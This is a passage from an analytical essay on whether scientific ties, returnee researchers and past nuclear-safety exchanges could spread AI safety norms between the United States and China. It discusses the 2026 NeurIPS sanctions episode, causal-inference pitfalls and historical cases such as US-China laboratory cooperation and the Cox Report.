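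Chinese scientists objected within days. Senior researchers resigned from conference roles, and the China Computer Federation, a professional society, urged its members to disengage unless NeurIPS changed the rule, according to Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026).

On 27 March the organisers backed down. NeurIPS (2026) explained that the handbook had linked to a tool covering far more restrictions than the conference had to follow, blamed a misunderstanding between the foundation and its lawyers, and apologised. It said its policy was unchanged from previous years and matched those of other international conferences.

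On the same day, the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), an influential national body, stopped taking applications for funding to attend the conference. Its *Statement* (2026) also said CAST would no longer accept the conference's 2026 papers as representative achievements in applications for its projects. Chinese researchers could still submit papers and attend with other funding, and CAST said it would still recognise the papers' academic influence if Chinese societies evaluated them fairly.

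CAST had not changed its position by mid-April, according to The Wire China. A Chinese scientist who had previously helped run reviewing for NeurIPS told the magazine that many colleagues had decided not to submit because they feared a paper there would look politically incorrect and damage their careers. CAST and other national bodies had also asked the organisers of Chinese AI conferences how to make those events more competitive.

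By December the break looked far from complete. Researchers from Peking University and the Chinese company Ant Group were on the NeurIPS organising committee. The conference had also invited Tie-Yan Liu, who heads the Zhongguancun Academy in Beijing and previously spent two decades at Microsoft's research arm. According to NetEase's *NeurIPS 2026 首度跨三洲办会* (2026), he is the first serving scholar at a mainland Chinese university or institute invited to speak at the main venue. He is to discuss how AI systems can learn from industrial work. The next morning, Satinder Singh of Google DeepMind is to discuss how to make AI agents follow human values. People who attend both talks will hear about a new capability and a safety problem within a day, but this only makes them aware of the problem.

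Sokolov and Kogan (2026) report in *NeurIPS 2026* that the main track grew to 7,896 papers, from 5,290 the year before. The total is not broken down by country, so it could include a record number of Chinese papers, or fewer than the organisers would otherwise have received.

Another conference gives some reason to doubt that official disapproval keeps Chinese researchers away. The China Computer Federation had downgraded IJCAI, a long-established AI conference, from its top category to its second. Chinese authors still submitted more than 4,000 papers to the 2026 meeting, over 60 per cent of the total, according to Leifeng's *IJCAI 2026 复盘局*. China had 669 registered participants, more than any other country, but Leifeng's reporter saw far fewer Chinese researchers at the venue in Bremen. One of the programme chairs blamed visa refusals for much of the gap. Researchers who cannot travel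 can still share their findings through papers, but they miss a week with foreign colleagues.

Some Americans are also wary of contact with Chinese researchers. Ren told The Wire China that people worry about whether they should even give a talk at a Chinese university. A computer scientist at an American public university said he was careful when dealing with Chinese colleagues, although all of his research was public. The data don't include ties that people avoid, and the most cautious people may be the first to avoid them. If those people are also the most careful about safety, the remaining ties would be worse at spreading safety norms than the ones that were lost. This is speculation, but a count of papers could not rule it out.

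### Why coauthors might act alike

The same publication record can result from influence, homophily or common exposure. Suppose a lab in Beijing starts writing papers with a safety researcher at Berkeley, and a year later it starts testing its models for dangerous abilities. The Berkeley researcher may have persuaded the lab, which is influence. The head of the lab may have already worried about such dangers and looked for a partner who shared the worry, which is homophily. Or a new regulation or a widely reported accident may have alarmed researchers in both places, which is common exposure.

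The statisticians Cosma Shalizi and Andrew Thomas showed in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (2011) that more data of the same kind will not usually solve the problem. If an unmeasured trait makes people more likely both to form a tie and to adopt a behaviour, one partner's behaviour predicts the other's later behaviour even when neither influences the other.

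A hypothetical example shows how large the illusion of influence can be. Suppose half of all laboratories are worried about dangerous abilities and half are not. A worried laboratory has a 40 per cent chance of running safety tests in a given year, and an unworried one has a 5 per cent chance. Laboratories write papers only with others in the same group, and no laboratory influences another.

A laboratory has a 36 per cent chance of running tests this year if its partner ran tests last year, and a 19 per cent chance if its partner ran none. Partners have no effect on this chance. The gap arises because a partner that ran tests is probably worried about safety, and the laboratory working with it probably is too. An analyst who didn't know which laboratories were worried would wrongly conclude that a careful partner nearly doubles the chance of testing.

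Looking only at laboratories that ran no tests last year, so that all start from the same point, does not fix this. The chances become 34 and 15 per cent, and the illusory effect is larger in relative terms than before. A year without tests is weak evidence about whether a laboratory is worried, and its choice of partner still reveals more. Measuring the worry directly would solve the problem, but a coauthorship database does not record it.

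In *Distinguishing Influence-Based Contagion from Homophily-Driven Diffusion in Dynamic Networks* (2009), Sinan Aral, Lev Muchnik and Arun Sundararajan measured how much of an apparent contagion was due to homophily, the tendency of similar people to form ties. They followed 27.4 million users of an instant-messaging network as a new mobile application spread among them. Users whose friends had adopted the application were more likely to adopt it themselves, as one would expect if friends persuade each other.

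They then compared each user who had an adopter among their friends with a user who had none but was about as likely to have one, judging by their characteristics and past behaviour. The comparison showed that earlier methods overestimated influence by 300 to 700 per cent, and that homophily explained more than half of what had looked like contagion. The remaining estimate of influence may still be too high, because the matching could only remove differences that the data recorded.

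The study's "more than half" figure can't be applied to AI laboratories, because installing an application takes almost no effort compared with a month of safety tests, and researchers choose coauthors for very different reasons than people choose friends. The study does show that homophily can account for most of the effect even when influence is real. This problem seems especially likely with safety researchers, because people who write about AI safety with a foreign colleague have usually shown an interest in the subject already.

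### A test that could tell them apart

A difference-in-differences study partly solves this problem by comparing changes instead of levels. For the United States and China, a researcher could take several hundred Chinese AI groups and record the share of each group's papers that report a safety test, such as a test for dangerous abilities. The researcher would then measure how much that share changes after a group's first joint paper with a foreign safety researcher, and compare this with the change over the same period in similar groups that have not written one.

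These figures are invented, and every group in the first row meets its foreign partner at the start of 2024:

| Share of papers that report a safety test | 2020–21 | 2022–23 | 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with a foreign safety coauthor from 2024 | 4% | 10% | 22% |
| Groups without one | 6% | 8% | 15% |

After the event, groups with a foreign safety coauthor report tests in 22 per cent of their papers, 7 percentage points more than the other groups. But they were already 2 points ahead. They also improved by 12 points, though some of that would have happened anyway, because the other groups improved by 7. The difference-in-differences estimate is

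(22 − 10) − (15 − 8) = 5 percentage points

Subtracting each group's starting level removes any fixed difference between the groups, including unmeasured differences in worry that stay constant over time. Subtracting the other groups' improvement then removes the effect of shared events, such as new laws and famous accidents, as long as those events affect both kinds of group equally.

The estimate depends on an assumption called parallel trends. Without the joint paper, the groups that wrote one would have changed by the same amount as the groups that didn't:

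E[Y₀(after) − Y₀(before) | partner] = E[Y₀(after) − Y₀(before) | no partner]

Here *Y*₀ is the share of papers that would report a safety test if the group had no foreign safety coauthor, and E is the average. Nobody can observe the left-hand side, because those groups did have one.

In this example, earlier years suggest that the assumption is not reasonable. Between 2020–21 and 2022–23, the groups that would later find a foreign partner improved by 6 points, and the others by 2. The first set was therefore already gaining 4 points more per period than the others before meeting any partner. If that trend had continued, it would account for 4 of the 5 points, leaving 1 for the partner. This pattern would appear if groups became interested in safety first and looked for foreign colleagues afterwards.

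A careful study would have to exclude the joint papers when measuring whether a Chinese group's safety practices changed. Otherwise, a foreign coauthor who insists on a safety test in the shared paper would make the group look changed, even if it never ran another one. The study should also date the collaboration from when the two sides start working together, perhaps a year or more before their paper appears. If it uses the publication date, some of the partner's influence will fall in the "before" period and the estimated effect will be too low.

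The estimate will also be too low if the practice spreads beyond the groups with foreign partners. Suppose a group in Shanghai learns to run the tests from its foreign partner and then teaches a group across the city. The second group counts as having no partner, so its improvement reduces the measured difference. A very effective research tie could therefore appear to have had little effect. Using comparison groups in other cities, with few contacts among the partnered groups, would reduce the problem.

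Foreign contact may also matter for reasons unrelated to safety. A group with foreign colleagues may write fuller papers to satisfy international reviewers, and so report safety tests it was already running. To check this, the study could add groups whose first foreign coauthor works on something else, such as image recognition. If their share of papers with safety tests rose from 9 to 19 per cent, that 10-point rise would be 3 points larger than the rise in groups without a foreign partner. Only 2 of the original 5 points would then depend on the partner's work in safety.

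The number of groups limits what such a study could find. Suppose that 100 groups have a foreign safety coauthor, 400 do not, and each publishes 20 papers per period. If the papers were independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval around the estimate of 5 points would run from about 2.5 to 7.5. With 10 partnered groups instead of 100, it would run from about −2 to 12, which includes no effect. Papers from the same group resemble each other, so the real intervals would be wider. The method may therefore work for universities but not for the developers whose precautions matter most, because there are so few of them.

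Ties that began or ended for reasons unrelated to the researchers' views on safety would help answer the question. If a visa rule stopped some groups from meeting foreign partners while similar groups could still travel, neither homophily nor a growing interest in safety would explain who lost contact. The NeurIPS rule seems a weak candidate because it lasted four days and the organisations on American sanctions lists are hardly a random sample of Chinese laboratories. CAST's decision may be more useful because it made attendance harder only for researchers who depend on its money.

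The same design could measure capability by tracking the share of a group's papers that set a record on a standard test. If a first joint paper with a foreign safety researcher raised that share and left safety testing unchanged, critics of research ties would have strong evidence. The databases that the Emerging Technology Observatory and Gallo and colleagues used for their counts could supply the dates of first joint papers, but someone would still have to record which papers report a safety test.

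## What do researchers who move between countries carry with them?

A doctoral student who spends several years in a laboratory abroad sees what colleagues check before they publish and hears what they think of people who skip the checks. A coauthor working from another country sees much less of this. If research ties spread burdensome safety norms, people who move should be among the best at spreading them. They should also be good at passing on tacit knowledge, which is why some Americans worry that their universities are training a rival's engineers. Economists have measured how much skill returnees pass on. For norms, the closest evidence concerns students, company directors and soldiers.

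### Who stays and who goes home

Most of the leading Chinese AI researchers who move to the United States stay there. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) started from a sample of 675 researchers with papers at NeurIPS 2019 and followed the 100 who had taken their first degree in China and worked at American institutions at the time. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese companies or universities, and three had gone elsewhere. Because the group was so small, the true share who return to China could be from about 5 to 18 per cent.

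A study of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, seems to suggest the opposite. Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart at the Hoover Institution (2026) looked up the careers of the 356 people who wrote the company's seven main papers. Of the 271 whose affiliations they could find, 145 had never had one outside China. Among those who had moved between countries, 70.3 per cent ended up in China.

The two results can both be true, because Sheehan and Zhuang started with people in America, while Johnston and Zegart started with people who wrote papers for a Chinese company. Suppose 1,000 Chinese researchers work in America and 100 of them go home, 50 to the same company. Anyone who follows the 1,000 will find that 10 per cent returned, while a survey of the company will find 50 people who used to work in America, all of whom returned. Johnston and Zegart conclude that the United States has a problem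 keeping the researchers it trains, but their sample can't show this, since someone who stayed at Google or Stanford would rarely appear in it.

The 70 per cent figure is oddly low, given that everyone in the sample had worked on a paper for a company in Hangzhou. Some may have left since, but errors in the data probably explain part of it. An earlier round of the study, *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025), took career histories from OpenAlex, a catalogue of research papers. It listed Boston Children's Hospital and the drug company Otsuka among the current employers of DeepSeek's authors. It also listed DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, among people who had moved back and forth between China and the United States.

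Many Chinese researchers share a name. If a catalogue merged two of them, one in China and one abroad, it would show a move that never happened and combine their citations. This might partly explain why the 80 DeepSeek authors with American ties appear to be the most cited group. The finding that over half the authors never left China is more reliable, because such errors would more often add a false foreign affiliation than omit a real one.

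Even when an American affiliation is recorded correctly, the author may have had little exposure to American habits. In the earlier round, 31 of the 49 authors with American ties had spent only one year in the United States.

Few people, then, can carry a safety norm from an American laboratory to a Chinese one, but some of them are influential. Of the ten returnees that Sheehan and Zhuang found, two founded companies, two took senior jobs at large technology companies and five became professors at leading universities. *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that returns are increasing across the sciences. But Udesky (2026) reports in *The number of China's elite scientists who have been trained abroad* that fewer of these scientists now have foreign training. Both can be true if more people are coming home while the number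 who never left grows even faster.

### What returnees do for their colleagues' research

The best evidence that returnees pass on skill is a 2026 working paper by Shihang Ru, Heiwai Tang, Bernard Yeung and Xinbei Zhou, which Stanford University researchers summarise in *China's Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home* (2026). Ru and colleagues collected more than 600,000 papers published in highly selective journals between 2003 and 2022. They counted scientists as returnees if they had ethnically Chinese names and moved from an overseas institution to one in China. By this definition, 31 scientists returned in 2004 and 1,409 in 2022.

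Ru and colleagues tracked local scientists' citations after their first paper with a returnee. They chose scientists who already had coauthors outside China, to rule out the benefit of simply having a first international contact. They adjusted each scientist's citation score for the number of coauthors and compared only scientists who published in the same year. The score rose by about 8 per cent in the year of the joint paper and was about 15 per cent higher three years later.

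A gain that grows over three years suggests learning, but it has other possible explanations. Returnees may choose to work with people whose work is already improving. Their friends abroad may also start citing the new partner, which would raise the partner's score without any gain in skill. Ru and colleagues suggest that returnees bring access to international networks, among other things.

They also found that one more returnee at a typical institution was associated with a gain of about 17 per cent among scientists there who had never written a paper with a returnee or a foreigner. Being near a returnee thus appeared to help at least as much as working with one, which is a little suspicious. The analysis controlled for each institution's existing strength, but an improving university may hire returnees and strengthen the rest of its staff at the same time.

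The study covered papers from chemistry, physics, life science and some general science journals, but not AI. The gains were concentrated in chemistry and physics, with weak or no effects in the life sciences, so the figures may not apply to AI. AI researchers publish much of their code, which leaves a returnee less to add, though published code doesn't contain everything a returnee knows. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told Times Higher Education that returnees carry tacit knowledge, such as a sense of which research questions are most useful.

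Shi, Liu and Wang (2023), in *Has China's Young Thousand Talents program been successful*, examined how returnees themselves fare, using the first four cohorts of the Young Thousand Talents programme. The programme, which began in 2011, pays young scientists to come to China. It requires them to work there full-time, whereas the wider Thousand Talents Plan often let recruits keep their American posts (Axios, *China talent program increased young scientists' productivity, study says*, 2023). According to Times Higher Education's *China's Young Thousand Talents fails to attract 'top' scientists*, the sample contained 339 people who accepted an offer and 73 who declined one and stayed overseas. This is a better comparison than most, because everyone in both groups had been judged worth recruiting.

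The people who accepted were good but generally not the very best, judging by what they had published before returning. After returning, they published more than their peers overseas. Much of the gap came from funding and larger teams, according to another Stanford summary, *Evaluating the Success of China's "Young Thousand Talents" STEM Recruitment Program*. The people who declined may have differed in other ways, such as having better prospects abroad, but the result suggests that what returnees achieve depends heavily on what their new employer gives them. A returnee who wants to spend a month testing a model for dangerous abilities also needs staff, computers and permission.

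### Foreign students and company directors

No study of norms follows colleagues as closely as Ru and colleagues did. The best-known one looks at whole countries. Spilimbergo (2009), in *Democracy and Foreign Education*, asked whether students who go to democracies make their own countries more democratic. He used records of where each country's students went from the 1950s onwards. A 2006 draft, *Foreign Students and Democracy*, gives the basic equation, which in simplified form is

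D(now) = *a* × D(five years ago) + *b* × education + *c* × students abroad + *d* × host democracy + country effects + year effects

D is a country's score on an index of democracy. "Students abroad" is the share of the country's population studying abroad. "Host democracy" is the average democracy score of the countries where they study, weighted by the number of students in each. Education, students abroad and host democracy are measured five years earlier. The country and year effects serve the same purpose as the two subtractions in a difference-in-differences study.

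Spilimbergo found that countries whose students went to democracies later became more democratic than their own past would predict, and the result was statistically significant on three indices of democracy. Countries whose students went to dictatorships did not show the same gain, so studying abroad was not in itself the cause.

The number of students a country sent abroad hardly seemed to matter. Host democracy has the same value whether a country sends ten students to France or ten thousand. If the students caused the change, host democracy should matter more for countries that send more of them. Spilimbergo tested this in the draft by adding the product of host democracy and the number of students to the equation, and it generally made no significant difference. The choice of host may therefore be partly a sign that a country is already opening up. Chilean students, for example, began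 to favour more democratic countries about five years before democracy returned to Chile.

Spilimbergo tested this objection by checking whether democracy at home predicted where students went. On two of the three indices, it didn't. But he used the level of democracy five years earlier, while the objection is that students and governments may anticipate a future change.

Some students also come home with ideas their hosts never meant to teach. Spilimbergo mentions Pol Pot, the Cambodian dictator, who studied engineering in France. What students study may matter too. The Journal of Politics blog's *Can You Teach Democracy?* reports that leaders educated at British and American universities carried out more liberal reforms than leaders educated elsewhere in Western Europe. It attributes this to technical students in much of Western Europe taking fewer courses in the humanities and social sciences.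 An AI student could likewise earn a doctorate at a university famous for safety research without taking a course on it.

The evidence on company directors is stronger because the researchers had a better comparison. In *The Brain Gain of Corporate Boards*, Giannetti, Liao and Yu (2015) used the fact that Chinese provinces began offering incentives to skilled emigrants at different times. Companies mostly recruit directors locally, so a new policy in one province gave companies there more candidates with foreign experience, while similar companies elsewhere had to wait. The timing had little to do with how well any particular company was doing. The researchers collected the biographies of 32,823 directors at 1,667 listed companies from 1999 to 2009.

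Companies that gained directors with foreign experience became more productive and later more profitable. They also did less "earnings management", or adjusting accounts to make profits look better or smoother than they are. Avoiding this practice is close to a norm, since it concerns what a company owes people who can't see inside it.

The main weakness is that the provinces were trying to attract exceptional people, who might have improved any board without having gone abroad. Giannetti and colleagues offer some evidence against this explanation. Directors with experience in countries with strong corporate governance were associated with less earnings management, while directors from countries known for good management, such as Germany and Sweden, were associated with more efficient operations. If talent alone explained these results, where the directors gained their experience should have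 mattered less. But Giannetti and colleagues acknowledge that people of different abilities may go to different countries.

Directors also have the formal power to question a company's managers, which a newly hired engineer does not. And honest accounts can benefit the company, because investors value companies they can trust. A practice that mostly protects strangers might spread less easily. Yet Wen and Song (2017) found that Chinese listed companies with returnee managers scored higher on corporate social responsibility between 2010 and 2014. They had no natural experiment like the provincial policies, though, and companies that care about their reputation may be keener to hire returnees.

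### Officers who trained in America

The United States trains foreign officers partly to teach them respect for human rights and civilian government, but the same courses also make them better soldiers. Military training is therefore unusually similar to a research tie that might pass on both a norm and a capability.

Savage and Caverley (2017), in *When human capital threatens the Capitol*, studied 189 countries from 1970 to 2009 and found that countries where the United States trained more officers had more coups. *Europe is training military forces in weak states* (2017), their article for general readers, estimates that the yearly chance of a coup in an average country rises from about 1 per cent to 2 per cent with such training. They argue that a government can divert some other kinds of military aid to protect itself, but the skill and prestige gained from training belong to the officers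 alone. Amadou Sanogo, who led the 2012 coup in Mali, had taken courses in Texas, Arizona, Virginia and Georgia, and came home so attached to the US Marines that he wore their badge without permission.

If Savage and Caverley are right, the training passed on the capability but not the norm, or the norm did not last. But the United States does not choose its trainees at random. It may send more help to countries where the army is already restless, and statistical controls may not fully remove that difference. The result also depends on which programmes are counted. *Norm Diffusion through US Military Training in Tunisia* (Grewal, 2022) cites a reanalysis that found a link between training and coups only for the two programmes Savage and Caverley studied, and no link across all American military training. Grewal also cites research finding that countries became more democratic after sending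 officers to the United States.

Grewal's study suggests why the results are so mixed. Tunisian officers who train abroad go almost exclusively to the United States and France, both democracies whose armies obey civilians. But the American military has become more political, and former officers often take senior government posts. Grewal surveyed 72 retired senior officers in 2016 and 253 serving and retired personnel in 2018. In both surveys, those trained in America were more willing than those trained in France to let serving soldiers vote and to see retired officers become president or defence minister.

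Officers told Grewal in interviews that they generally had no say in where they went, which makes it less likely that those who already held such views had chosen America. Several also said that watching American officers outside the classroom had influenced them. The study is therefore some of the better evidence that people absorb norms abroad, and it suggests that they copy what their hosts do as well as what they teach. The surveys are small, though, and measure opinions, so they show at most that officers endorse these norms.

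In *Soldiers' Dilemma*, Joyce (2022) tested what happens to such opinions under pressure. She asked Liberian soldiers, whose army the United States had helped to train, to consider a political leader who orders the army to repress a protest. Two of the norms they had learned would then conflict, because obeying the leader would mean violating human rights. Soldiers who heard this scenario gave less priority to human rights and more to the unity of the army. The effect was strongest among those with the most American training.

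In the Modern War Institute's *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Joyce concludes that training can teach soldiers liberal norms, but that they may abandon those norms unless institutions such as military courts back them up. Her evidence comes from one country and a hypothetical order. Still, a researcher who returns home believing in testing is in a similar position if their employer wants to release a model before a competitor does. A rule that lets the testing team block a release might then matter more than where the team's members studied.

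### Honest research and safe laboratories

Direct evidence about returnees' research integrity or laboratory safety is much harder to find than evidence about their productivity. Databases record who wrote a paper and who cited it, but rarely that a laboratory had a near-accident or that a colleague insisted on repeating an experiment before publishing it.

Whether retractions show that foreign colleagues keep Chinese researchers honest depends on how many Chinese papers have foreign coauthors in the first place. Chemistry World's *More than half of all retracted papers are from China, analysis finds* describes a study of 46,000 retractions by ten publishers. Chinese institutions appeared on more than half of the retracted papers, and over 91 per cent of those papers listed no international collaborators. If 80 per cent of all Chinese papers had no international collaborators, journals would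 be retracting such papers at about two and a half times the rate of joint ones. If 91 per cent had none, the two rates would be about the same.

The count also doesn't identify returnees, because they can write papers with only colleagues in China. And some authors retract papers because of honest mistakes, not misconduct. He Jiankui trained in the United States before he edited the genes of human embryos, but one notorious case doesn't show how common misconduct is among returnees.

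Jian Li and Eryong Xue of Beijing Normal University interviewed 18 researchers at three leading Chinese universities who had returned from abroad, according to Times Higher Education. The returnees struggled with local customs in hiring, publishing and networking, and missed the international peer review they had known abroad. They had evidently brought expectations home, but many of these concerned things that an individual cannot set up alone. A researcher cannot set up AI incident reporting alone either, because it requires someone to report to and some assurance that the company won't punish the person who reports.

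### Returnees who lead Chinese AI companies

A founder can change how an organisation works more easily than a junior professor can. Yang Zhilin studied at Tsinghua University as an undergraduate, then did his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, where he wrote papers with some of the field's most influential researchers. In 2023 he founded Moonshot AI in China. According to Sheehan and Zhuang, the company has raised more than a billion dollars, and its Kimi models are among the best that anyone can download. His technical training abroad very probably helped, although nobody can say how he would have done if he had stayed at Tsinghua.

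It is much less clear what Yang could have learned about safety. Published safety frameworks date only from September 2023, so he cannot have picked up that practice as a doctoral student. He may have learned more general habits, such as reporting a model's failures along with its successes. But many of the practices that people now hope returnees will carry began after those returnees finished their degrees. Researchers who left recently, preferably from a company rather than a university, would be better evidence of whether American training spreads these practices.

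Yao Shunyu, one of these researchers, was prominent at OpenAI before he moved to Tencent and became its chief AI scientist, as Nikkei Asia reports in *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. OpenAI had already published a safety framework when he left. Tencent endorsed testing without him, since it signed the Chinese safety commitments of December 2024 while he was still in America. He could only have affected what it did next, such as whether it tested its models more thoroughly.

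DeepSeek signed the same commitments, although over half of its authors with known careers had never held a post abroad. So a company can endorse a safety norm without a staff of returnees. It may need them to put the norm into practice, but the public record offers little evidence on that. DeepSeek's paper on its V3 model lists 148 contributors under research and engineering, 30 under data annotation and 17 under business and compliance, by Zegart and Johnston's count. The compliance staff's job titles don't show whether they tested the model for dangerous abilities or worked on the registration and content rules that Chinese law imposes on every developer.

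Published careers and company documents can show that a leader had the chance to learn a testing practice and that the company later said it followed it. They can't show that the leader was the reason, because a regulator, a customer or a colleague who never left China might have asked for the same test. Better evidence would be an internal proposal for the test with the returnee's name on it, or interviews with the people who had to approve the delay for testing. Knowing which proposals the company turned down would help even more, because a returnee who argued for a month of testing and lost would leave the same public record as one who never raised the subject.

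## Did contact between weapons scientists make rivals' nuclear arsenals safer?

An accidental nuclear explosion or a launch by a rogue crew could start a war that neither side wanted, so each nuclear power has a reason to want its rival's weapons to be safe. Since the 1960s, American officials have had to decide several times whether to help a rival protect its weapons. The experts who could help were often scientists who had met their counterparts abroad.

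Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, compares four of these decisions in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024). He argues that the outcome depended on how complicated the safety technology was and how well the engineers on the two sides knew each other.

### Coded locks and sensors

A permissive action link is a coded lock built into a nuclear weapon so that a crew without the code cannot arm it. The first American versions, installed in weapons in Europe in the early 1960s, were little more than combination locks. Later ones sit deep inside the weapon, where a thief would struggle to bypass them, and disable the weapon after too many wrong guesses.

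An environmental sensing device mainly protects against accidents. It prevents a weapon from arming until it detects the conditions of a real attack, such as the acceleration of a missile launch. A fall from a lorry doesn't produce those conditions, so the warhead stays unarmed.

### Why some devices require engineers to meet

An official can explain the idea of a simple coded lock in one sentence while revealing almost nothing about American warheads, and a competent weapons laboratory can work out the rest.

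A modern lock or sensor is much harder to share because it is part of the weapon's design. Engineers can hardly explain how to fit one without discussing the weapon around it. The recipients also need tacit knowledge. According to Ding, regular contact between engineers lets them pass on this knowledge and builds enough trust for each side to believe that the other is not simply collecting secrets.

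His argument combines the two conditions like this:

| | Little regular contact between engineers | Regular contact between engineers |
|---|---|---|
| **Simple technology** | Sharing is possible, because the idea is enough (Soviet Union, 1961–1963) | Sharing is possible, and the contact is not essential |
| **Complex technology** | Sharing is unlikely (China, 1990–1999; Pakistan, 1998–2003) | Sharing is possible (Russia, 1994–2007) |

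This resembles the difference between simple and complex contagion, except that the repeated contact is for teaching rather than persuasion. An engineer learning to build a sensor may need only one good teacher, but may need that teacher for a long time. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) draws a similar lesson from the coded locks, namely that a record of contact between experts can make later cooperation possible.

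Ding's theory explains when a state will share safety technology but not whether the rival will use it, which needs a separate judgement in each case.

### The Soviet Union, 1961–1963

The Kennedy administration wanted Soviet weapons to have coded locks too, and it shared the idea but not the hardware. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the locks in a public speech in Michigan. Ding also describes a 1963 meeting of the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from East and West discussed nuclear dangers informally.

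The main Pugwash conference that year took place in Dubrovnik in September. The organisation's newsletter, Pugwash (1963), lists 64 participants from 24 countries, including 13 Americans and 11 Soviets. Its press statement covers surprise attacks, nuclear-free zones and the monitoring of a test ban, but not coded locks. The omission is only weak evidence against Ding's account, because much of what people say privately at such meetings never reaches a press statement. The public record can show that the relevant people attended the same conference without showing what they told each other about locks.

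Soviet scientists very probably heard of the idea of permissive action links, since anyone could have read McNaughton's speech. The evidence that they acted on it is much weaker. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, writes that early Soviet weapons had no such devices, and that these came "much later". The long delay leaves time for many other causes, though American influence is still possible.

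The Soviet Union also had its own reasons for strict control, and may not have needed Americans to suggest locks for its arsenal. Its first weapons were stored in pieces that only specialised crews could assemble, and the nuclear industry, rather than the army, kept them for a decade. Even after the military took over, bombers did not patrol with nuclear weapons on board, and the early ballistic missiles stood on duty without warheads. Later, the designers of the launch system aimed to make an unauthorised launch about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid, according to an interview Podvig conducted in 2002.

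The system that eventually emerged does rely on codes. According to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a book chapter on the Soviet and Russian systems, a launch order must include release codes, and the equipment normally cannot transmit the order until the leadership has issued a preliminary command. But the chapter relies on a few unclassified reports and warns that almost no information about the Russian system is public.

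Codes can also serve different purposes in different countries. An American president might value a lock because it keeps generals from acting alone. According to FAS's *Strategic Command and Control*, Russia's General Staff holds the codes and could launch missiles with or without political approval. Podvig describes a system that gives political leaders more control, because they must authorise the preliminary command. If FAS is right, the Soviet Union adopted a similar safety technology without the norm of civilian control that Americans associate with it.

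### China, 1990–1999

Chinese weapons scientists asked for American help with coded locks well before the period Ding studies. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) traces the request to a 1982 visit by Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, who toured China's nuclear test site at Lop Nur. Agnew took the request back to Washington, but Department of Energy officials refused it because they said the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty did not allow such help. Agnew thought the refusal was very short-sighted. The legal argument also looks rather weak, because the treaty forbids helping states without nuclear weapons to make them and counts China as a state that has them.

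The Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026) in Monterey published an account by Siegfried Hecker, who directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997 and took part in much of what he describes. The account is unusually detailed, but Hecker is defending a programme he helped create and a laboratory he ran.

In 1994 he visited China twice. At the China Institute of Atomic Energy, a civilian institute in Beijing, he found safety and security practices that were "lax or non-existent". He and his colleagues concluded that China's weapons designers had put reliability first and depended on careful handling for safety. The weapons did not seem to have one-point safety, meaning a weapon will not produce a significant nuclear explosion if its conventional explosive goes off at a single point. Nor did they seem to contain insensitive high explosives, which are much less likely to go off by accident.

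Hecker wanted to work on these problems with the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's nuclear weapons. He proposed starting with ordinary scientific research to build trust. The academy's scientists were keen. One of its leaders, Du Xiangwan, told him, "we are writing a paper together, and today we finished the introduction."

The American government allowed much less than Hecker had hoped. The State Department limited the programme to nonproliferation and the protection of nuclear material, and six government bodies supervised it. Hecker says Los Alamos lost its close ties with the Chinese weapons scientists as a result. This was several years before any public scandal. More than a decade of visits had persuaded officials to approve some cooperation, but not to discuss the safety of the weapons themselves.

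Within those limits, American and Chinese experts worked on material protection, control and accounting, which means guarding uranium and plutonium and keeping records good enough to show if any goes missing. Joint projects began in 1997. In June 1998 the two sides spent a week in Beijing showing Chinese officials how locks, sensors and records could work together to protect a site.

Longer ties had already produced results at civilian sites. By July 1994 five Chinese specialists had completed long stays at American laboratories. According to Hecker, these scientists formed the foundation of China's system for keeping track of nuclear material, which they first applied at the Qinshan and Daya Bay power plants. This is good evidence of adoption through research ties, because the people who trained in America set up the system at home. However, China had joined the International Atomic Energy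 Agency in 1984 and would have needed a system of this kind anyway.

China made its weapons safer without American help on locks or explosives. In July 1996 it tested a weapon with insensitive high explosives. American experts suspected in 1994 that Russia might have helped China with coded locks. If Russia did, China got the technology despite the American refusal to help, which only gave another country the chance to supply it.

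### What the Cox Report charged

The laboratory exchanges ended after a congressional committee accused China of stealing American weapons secrets. The committee, led by Republican congressman Christopher Cox, began in 1998 by investigating American satellite companies, then took up a separate intelligence case. In 1995 an informant had approached the CIA in Taiwan with evidence that China had detailed information about the W-88, an American warhead for submarine missiles, and some information about six other warheads. Investigators suspected that the information had come from the weapons laboratories.

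The committee finished its classified report in January 1999. It concluded that China had stolen design information on America's most advanced nuclear weapons and could use it in its next generation of missiles. In March the New York Times reported a breach at Los Alamos, and two days later the government announced that it had fired Wen Ho Lee, a scientist at the lab.

Scholars at Stanford University found factual errors and unwarranted conclusions in the report, and complained that readers could not tell what China had learned from spying and what it had learned from published sources. Prosecutors never charged Lee with espionage. He pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information, and the judge apologised to him, though Hecker still calls Lee's security violations "egregious". In 2000 the New York Times admitted that it had trusted government sources too much in its coverage.

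In April 1999, an official review panel under Admiral David Jeremiah reached a more balanced verdict. It confirmed that China had obtained classified information through espionage, including at least basic design information on the W-88, and that this had probably sped up its weapons work. But the panel thought China had more likely used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American warheads, and it saw no effect yet on the weapons China had deployed. It also recommended a separate study of contacts between the laboratories, because those contacts might be useful for weapons safety and control.

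The panel's findings make the charge of theft hard to dismiss altogether, but they do not show that secrets leaked through the exchanges on nuclear security. A spy could steal a design even if engineers from the two countries never met to discuss alarms and inventories. Hecker also says that nobody has proved the accusations of Chinese espionage at Los Alamos.

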